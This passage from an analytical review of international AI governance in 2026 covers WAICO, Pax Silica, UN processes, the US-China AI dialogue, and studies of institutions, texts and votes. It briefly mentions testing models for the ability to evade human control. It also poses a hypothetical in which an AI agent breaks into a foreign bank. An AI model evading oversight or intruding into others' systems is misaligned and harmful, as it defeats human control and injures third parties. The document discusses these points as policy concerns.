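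Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, treat the same diplomacy as a commercial threat. Chinese regulation determines what data developers can train a model on, what the model may generate, and how they must register it before offering it to the public. A state-linked think tank's safety benchmark includes a category for politically sensitive content, such as territorial sovereignty. If other countries copied such rules, Chinese companies would already comply, while American companies would have to build a censored version or stay out of those markets.

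Wong and Fedasiuk's argument is weakest where it moves from spreading technology to spreading rules. They are right that cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are popular abroad, but a ministry in Nairobi could run one without adopting any Chinese regulations. They also concede that China's engagement may be more performance than substance, but think it earns goodwill either way. They recommend that the United States take part in multilateral AI governance and shape it, as do supporters of overlapping institutions.

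In the Chinese account of these years, the United States is mostly responsible for the split. Yao et al. (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report for a forum at the Shanghai conference, blame great-power competition for worsening fragmentation. They cite American export controls on chips, efforts with allies to remove China from supply chains, and an official aim that they describe as an "absolute capability gap". They see the UN becoming the centre of a more orderly system, with groups such as the G20 and BRICS increasingly connected to it. They present WAICO as a platform for the Global South and don't count it as part of the fragmentation.

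Yao et al. describe China and the United States as both developing tests, compliance templates and risk classifications at home and then trying to attract other countries to them. Wong and Fedasiuk accuse China of doing this. The two sides therefore agree on much of what is happening but disagree about who is responsible.

Yao et al. expect the costs to fall on companies and smaller states. They quote a forecast by the market research firm IDC that by 2028 about 70 per cent of multinationals will have to run separate AI systems in different jurisdictions, though differences between allies' laws could produce this result as well as rivalry with China. A small country that chooses one power's technology may also find it expensive to leave, because its data formats and compliance procedures come to depend on that choice. To limit the damage, Yao et al. propose "interface-based cooperation" in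 areas such as data formats, evaluation tools and how models connect, which would preserve technical interoperability between the blocs even if their laws diverged.

### Whether the most advanced AI is a separate issue

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, argues that the theory of regime complexes fits only half of AI governance. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at many kinds of tasks. Max uses "low AGI" for commercial systems open to the public and "high AGI" for those that states develop for military, intelligence and strategic purposes. He accepts that commercial AI has a regime complex, in which standards bodies, the EU's AI Act and American risk guidance overlap but share basic commitments. On the strategic side, he sees only opposed security programmes with no shared norms or means of verification, and therefore no regime.

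Max explains this with a psychological theory that people think concretely about what they deal with directly and abstractly about what is remote. An engineer and a regulator who meet regularly will argue about a particular test, while a defence planner who has never met his counterpart reasons from a general image of the enemy. Max concludes that commercial cooperation rarely softens strategic rivalry, and that rivalry spreads to commerce mainly when a government deliberately imposes it, for example through sanctions. He expects cooperation and competition to continue side by side indefinitely.

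Max relies on a precedent from a 2020 study of relations between the EU and Russia, which found that trade, energy supplies and academic exchanges had survived years of political crisis. He calls this a stable equilibrium. But Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended much of that cooperation, which suggests that commercial ties stay separate from strategic conflict only until the conflict becomes severe enough.

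The distinction is also hard to apply to AI because the most capable models are commercial products. In 2026 the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, and according to Tanner and colleagues, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. Their companies wanted to buy a model that Washington treated as a security matter. In June an executive order also set up a classified process for deciding which frontier models to cover, with the National Security Agency among the lead agencies.

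Max expects governments to fight over the boundary between commercial and strategic AI, and cites American chip controls as a case of reclassifying commercial goods as strategic. But if a system counts as strategic whenever a government restricts it, the distinction can't be used to predict where cooperation will fail. It works better for weapons and intelligence programmes, where secrecy rules out most inspection. Even there it is too absolute, because governments do discuss autonomous weapons at the UN.

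### Doubts about the two blocs

AI governance can split into rival camps only if those camps do something, and participants in a July 2026 Brookings discussion doubted that WAICO did. Tanner and colleagues report that participants saw few high-level signatories, no Western countries and few African ones, and called it "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They thought China had done more to help other countries build capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Several were also unsure what Pax Silica offered, since it had no public roadmap and little money for its ambitions.

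They spoke a week after the signing, when WAICO could hardly have shown results. Optics can also matter. In 1976 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution against International Monetary Fund loans to apartheid South Africa. Morse and Keohane consider the resolution purely symbolic at the time, but think it may have contributed to the change in attitudes that later restricted such loans. Some Brookings participants worried that WAICO and Pax Silica together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two sides.

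China's own documents give another reason for doubt. Its 2025 action plan calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, and it and Zambia chair a group of some eighty countries and UN entities on building AI capacity. Basu suspects that China favours the UN because it increasingly believes it can control the organisation. He may be right about the motive, but China still helps keep the UN central by taking its arguments there. WAICO would be stronger evidence of a split if it began issuing standards that contradicted those of existing bodies.

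In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, the economist García-Herrero (2026) expects a real break in hardware and a porous one in software. Governments can divide hardware because only a few companies make advanced chips and the machines that print them, and because customs officers can count and stop physical goods. Models are much harder to contain. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall them. Developers can also train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation that is difficult to detect.

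Companies' behavior seems to support her view. The Brookings participants observed that several companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable, or were combining the two. But using the same models across borders doesn't make the rules compatible. The same participants thought that the United States and China might set different standards for AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks on their own. A company could then run one model everywhere and still face contradictory obligations. Governments may also come under pressure to choose sides. Washington has reportedly warned signatories of its June statement on AI that they can't belong to both camps. Kazakhstan, which has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, is an early test of how serious Washington is about that warning.

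### Safety in parallel

Some analysts accept the division and ask how to live with it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* tells readers to stop waiting for summits to produce global rules. The article covers the adoption of AI and explicitly excludes chips and data centres. It argues that the important decisions will increasingly be made where AI is used, such as in banks assessing credit and laboratories developing diagnostics, and that companies able to handle incompatible rules will shape what follows. This is sensible advice for a large company with a compliance department, but a small firm may not be able to afford to follow it. Learning to navigate different laws also does nothing about an accident in one country that harms people in another.

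Sheehan (2026) is mainly concerned with such accidents in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, another Carnegie analysis. He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now. Instead he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems for its own reasons, whatever the other does, while the two exchange information. The important decisions would be domestic. He thinks it matters far more that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they agree to do the same things.

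The most useful thing to share would be methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. The United States has more experience of this research, though Sheehan doesn't assume its lead will last. China has more experience of regulation. Over four years it has built a system of compulsory registration and testing, backed by technical standards, which it has since used to label AI-generated content and regulate companion chatbots. Sheehan doesn't want Americans to copy China's rules, many of which conflict with free speech, but thinks they could learn from the system used to apply them. Official talks would cover sensitive subjects, and unofficial meetings of experts would cover the rest.

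Sharing testing methods is risky because knowing how to test for an ability can help someone create it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable is worth giving even to an adversary. But nobody can measure the two effects that precisely in advance, and officials who disagree about a technique will disagree about the numbers. If the details seem too risky to share, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss their general approach to testing instead.

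Neither government has to believe the other's promises for this to work. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, American officials can't just accept that, but they can ask which tests the Chinese use and what happens when a model fails, and a vague answer is informative. Sheehan wants each side to be confident that the other understands the problem, which he separates from confidence in the other's intentions. Combined with an analysis of the other side's interests, confidence in its understanding helps predict what it will do.

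He also expects the exchange to slow the race a little, since leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume there are none. But if the talks revealed that one government was doing very little, they would confirm the other's fears and might strengthen the case for racing.

Sheehan insists that the talks must not become a trade of more Chinese work on safety for looser American controls on chips. He argues that safety work is complex and never finished, so it needs people who want to solve the problem, and a government that did it as a concession would do it half-heartedly. He would walk away if Chinese officials wanted only that trade. Beijing may not be so ready to keep the two issues separate, since its delegate complained about export controls at the Security Council.

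He admits that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. He doesn't specify how they would know that they needed to, and adapting quickly would be difficult if it meant negotiating a treaty.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, their governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. They settled its form at the second, in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word and announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The two sides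 also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans close to what Sheehan had recommended in July. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods of testing models and the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents. But in September, the article reports, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

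The channel is the most concrete result, but important details are missing. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Suppose a Chinese developer discovered that one of its agents had broken into a foreign bank. A warning would help American banks defend themselves, but it would also reveal the agent's capabilities to Washington. Without an agreed threshold, Chinese officials could decide the incident wasn't serious enough to report, and American officials could do the same if the roles were reversed.

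At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump gave no details, and said that they had discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it. The agreement went ahead even though the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the meeting. That fits Sheehan's view that the two subjects can be kept apart, but the leaders also discussed tariffs, farm purchases and oil shipments, and outsiders can't tell whether either side gave something up in exchange for the guardrails.

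## What studies of members, texts and votes show

Much of the argument over whether AI institutions can work together depends on how the institutions divide their work, what their texts emphasise, which countries belong to them and how governments vote. Researchers can check all of these, but political scientists have only recently begun to do so systematically. The largest survey of the institutions covers only the period before WAICO and Pax Silica appeared.

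### How the institutions divide their work

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) set out an agenda for this research in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They thought most existing work merely described the rules or advised policymakers. They wanted researchers to map how centralised the rules were, how many were binding, and whether they covered AI in general or a single use such as weapons. Researchers would then try to explain the pattern. For a first look, they used an inventory kept by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. It listed 166 initiatives by international organisations and 154 by national authorities between 2015 and 2021.

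Such counts depend heavily on who keeps the list. At the time, the OECD's database held more than 700 national AI policy initiatives, over four times as many as the Council of Europe's. A list of new initiatives can also miss rules that governments add to old agreements. In 2015, for instance, governments amended the 1968 Vienna road traffic convention to deal with autonomous vehicles.

Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg (2025) coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. Guey and colleagues call the study the first systematic analysis of the AI regime complex. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* describes a mapping of the same field from 2015 to 2024 by scale, diversity, density and hierarchy.

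These results pose a problem for supporters of overlapping institutions. Klein and Patrick's design relies on different bodies doing different jobs, but most bodies in the survey apparently did similar ones. Henning and Pratt also consider low hierarchy combined with weak differentiation the least promising case. However, two institutions can do the same job compatibly, and a survey of how institutions relate to one another doesn't show whether their aims conflict. Newer bodies could also change the result in either direction. The UN's Scientific Panel and Pax Silica have fairly distinct jobs, while WAICO's plans for capacity building overlap with existing UN work.

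### An index of what institutions are for

Guey and colleagues added a measure of aims. They chose fifteen prominent cases to represent the Western, UN, Chinese-led and Global South parts of the field. In each founding text they scored the emphasis on seven families of principles at 0, 0.5 or 1, and they combined five of the scores into one index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

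WAICO and a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies score highest, at +2.0. China's 2023 initiative and the African Union's AI strategy score +1.5, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics scores +1.0. The UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel, coded as one case, score 0. The G7's Hiroshima process scores −1.5, and the EU's AI Act scores lowest, at −2.0. A second scale measures how open membership is. Guey and colleagues conclude that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine universal membership with an emphasis on sovereignty and development.

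UNESCO is a problem for that conclusion because it too has universal membership and a positive score, only half a point below that of China's 2023 initiative. Guey and colleagues describe it as near the centre, but the centre of their index is hard to identify. The formula adds three terms and subtracts two, so scores can run from −2 to +3, and a text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1.0.

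Averaging each side before subtracting would correct this and produce a scale from −1 to +1. Only a few combinations of scores fit the published totals, so the effect is easy to work out. WAICO would score between 0.5 and 0.67, and UNESCO would score between 0 and 0.17 if its text earned full marks for rights. The correction strengthens Guey and colleagues' case, since it moves UNESCO close to the centre and leaves WAICO well to one side.

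Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a second coder would reach the same scores. The smallest step on their scale is half a point, so one different judgement about one principle could put UNESCO level with China's initiative. They may also count openness twice, as a principle in the index and in the membership scale. If so, their finding that open bodies lean towards development comes partly from how they built the measure.

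The texts also differ greatly in kind. Guey and colleagues scored WAICO on what Chinese leaders had announced, before it had an agreement or any members. The AI Act is a law about products sold in Europe and has little reason to discuss poor countries' access to technology, which the EU promotes elsewhere. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a partnership that the EU launched with the Smart Africa Alliance in December 2024 to build secure networks and improve data governance. The score of −2.0 therefore describes the AI Act fairly but not the EU as a whole. WAICO's score needs revisiting now that governments have signed its founding agreement, and Guey and colleagues released their data partly so that others could do this.

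Their simplest result is the most convincing. A separate scale rates each case from 0 to 2 for its emphasis on closing the global AI divide. None of the eight Western and like-minded cases scores 2, and six score 0. Six of the other seven score 2. This comparison avoids the lopsided formula but still relies on the same coders.

Demand for development also seems to extend well beyond countries close to China. In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments ranked capacity building first, while most other groups chose safety. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most governments represent developing countries, so their first choice is roughly what one would expect if each answered for itself. An overall ranking also can't show whether the American and Chinese governments differed. But it does suggest that WAICO's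 agenda is close to what many governments already want. A country could join for the training without siding with China on other issues.

### Shared topics and what they conceal

Studies of larger collections of documents find more agreement. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) reports on 1,041 policy documents that a project at Cambridge's Bennett School collected from international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, NATO, the African Union and the G20. The documents converged on what AI governance should achieve, including accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers, but differed on how to achieve it. Turobov writes that the prevailing story of great-power competition had suggested the project would find fragmentation instead.

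Turobov's main example is transparency. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) emphasizes having officials approve a system before anyone uses it. The Southeast Asian group ASEAN says people should be told when AI has affected a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense locally, and the G20 relies on common principles. Turobov calls these approaches functionally equivalent because they all let people examine, contest and correct an AI system's decisions.

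That is doubtful. Suppose a bank's software rejects a farmer's loan application. Under a disclosure rule, she learns that software was involved and can ask for a review, if one exists. Under a prior-approval rule, an official may have examined the software carefully, but she might never find out that it played a part. Both rules are about transparency, and a company could comply with both, but they give the farmer different powers. Turobov's essay also doesn't explain how his team coded the documents, so an outsider can't tell how similar two aims had to be to count as the same.

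As Guey and colleagues recount, Jobin and two co-authors examined 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019. They found apparent agreement on a few principles but wide disagreement about what the principles meant and how to apply them. The same could easily be true of a collection of a thousand documents.

Singh, Dua and Shehu (2026) studied national AI strategies, which more than 70 countries have published since 2016. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates the mix of topics in each document. Countries with similar mixes form a cluster. Singh summarises the results in Project Syndicate's *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (2026). EU countries form a cluster focused on balancing competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, and Latin American countries form one focused on building on their existing digital infrastructure.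 Spain appears in both clusters. The United States and China do not cluster with any other country.

This counts against a simple picture of two blocs, in which allies' strategies would resemble their leader's, but it is weaker evidence about international rules. The American and Chinese strategies are mainly concerned with global dominance, research and scientific expertise, and few other countries could realistically aim for dominance. Japan can join Pax Silica even if its strategy looks nothing like the American one. A topic model also can't show whether two governments that write about the same subject want the same thing.

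Singh and Turobov explain the similarities differently. Singh thinks countries are learning from one another, and that "something like global cooperation" is already under way. Turobov thinks institutions reached similar priorities separately because they faced similar problems. He expects this kind of agreement to be more durable than a negotiated one. The similarities alone don't establish either explanation. To show learning, researchers would need evidence such as one government citing another's strategy, or officials describing what they borrowed.

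The United States and China also share some concerns about AI. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising topics for US–China dialogues on AI safety and governance*, compared more than forty American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and found considerable overlap, for example in worries about transparency and reliability. Unofficial meetings between experts have gone into more detail and, according to the ITU, have covered thresholds for computing power, registration of models and methods of evaluating risk. The two governments reached a narrower agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, would keep the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Overlap between documents is useful for choosing what to discuss, but the two countries could share a concern and still refuse to allow each other to carry out inspections.

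### Which countries belong to which bodies

In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI reported that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, attributes much of the pressure for a larger UN role to that exclusion. All seven initiatives were outside the UN, and one was a G7 statement, so no country outside the G7 could have taken part in all of them.

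Formally, the gap has since narrowed considerably. Every member state has a seat in the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel's members come from all five UN regions, and WAICO has given dozens of governments a founding role in an AI organisation. But poor countries may be unable to afford to use their seats. Zambia complained in November 2026 that these countries had no secured resources to take part meaningfully in the Dialogue's second session.

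Shortly before 29 countries signed WAICO's agreement, Guey and colleagues predicted that its members would be mostly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, that its rules would set no political condition for joining, and that its membership would overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI, which was founded in 2020 on shared democratic values.

The predictions look sound so far. Official and press accounts name eleven members: China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Kazakhstan, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam. None of them belonged to the Global Partnership in 2024, when it merged with the OECD's work on AI. They include a large democracy, a one-party state and an Islamic republic, which suggests that WAICO does not screen members for their political values. However, a Chinese spokesman reportedly counted 38 founding members in November, so the accounts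 cover less than a third of them and may favour the better-known countries. Participants in the July Brookings discussion also noted few African signatories, which is surprising for an organisation aimed at the Global South.

Even a full list of members wouldn't show whether WAICO is a rival to Western-led bodies or a caucus that will take developing countries' positions to the UN, because either would attract much the same members. Its decisions will be more informative, especially if it writes its own standards.

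Kazakhstan is the only confirmed member of both WAICO and Pax Silica. This comparison covers the eleven known WAICO members and only seventeen of the 24 signatories that Pax Silica had after its June 2026 summit, so the true overlap may be larger, though it is unlikely to be very large. Countries that join different organisations still often meet in a third. In July 2026 Rwanda's president, the head of Salesforce and the head of the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues list the leaders of Kazakhstan, Togo and Singapore among them, alongside executives from Nvidia, Google and Anthropic. Togo has signed up to WAICO and Singapore to Pax Silica. The commission's priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which does not require anyone to choose a side.

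### How governments vote

UN votes come closest to a common test of how governments act, because almost every government can take part. The votes have become more divided since 2024.

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI (US-led) | No vote | | |
| July 2024 | AI capacity building (Chinese-led) | No vote | | |
| Late 2025 | AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |
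| February 2026 | Appointment of the Scientific Panel | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | AI governance and development (Russian-led), in committee | 79 | 57 | 47 |

The American text of 2024 had broad support. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports more than 120 co-sponsors and backers besides the United States, and China was one of them, according to the Morning Star. The United States then supported the Chinese text. But agreeing on a resolution required little of either government, and the two were already in conflict elsewhere. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize Global AI* reports that China's ambassador used the occasion to attack proposed American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, which he said could divide the world's standards and rules.

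The US position has changed more than the texts have. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US explanation that it feared "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control." The United Nations record shows that Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi also voted against the 2025 resolution, so the vote did not split countries into American and anti-American camps. In February 2026, only Paraguay joined the United States in opposing the appointment of the Scientific Panel, according to a later United Nations record.

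The November vote was much closer. Russia introduced the draft in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and reports 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release, reports 47.

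Little of the reported criticism concerned the draft's basic aims. Much like the American resolution of 2024, the text excludes military uses and requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The EU objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States did object to the substance, saying that the draft favoured particular technologies. A Russian diplomat said instead that supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of a few countries and corporations, and that Western states tried to stop them.

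The sponsor may have mattered as much as the subject. Many governments have opposed Russia at the UN since its invasion of Ukraine, and a similar draft from Brazil or Kenya might have done better. Twelve of the thirteen texts the committee approved in that round went to a vote, including one on sand and dust storms, so AI was not the only subject that lacked consensus. But the opposition to the AI draft was unusually large. Only three countries voted against the dust storm text, and three against a draft on trade and development.

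Developing countries did not act as one bloc either. About two-fifths of the UN's members voted for the draft, far fewer than the number of developing countries. Mexico voted for it but wanted the committee to respect the existing mandates of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Paraguay voted against. Zambia, which co-chairs the UN group on AI capacity building with China, abstained because it was concerned about resources. These governments apparently cared more about money and procedure than about siding with a bloc.

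The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. If most WAICO members support it and most Pax Silica members oppose it, the case for two camps will be stronger. It will still be limited, because a government can vote for a nonbinding resolution without changing its own rules.
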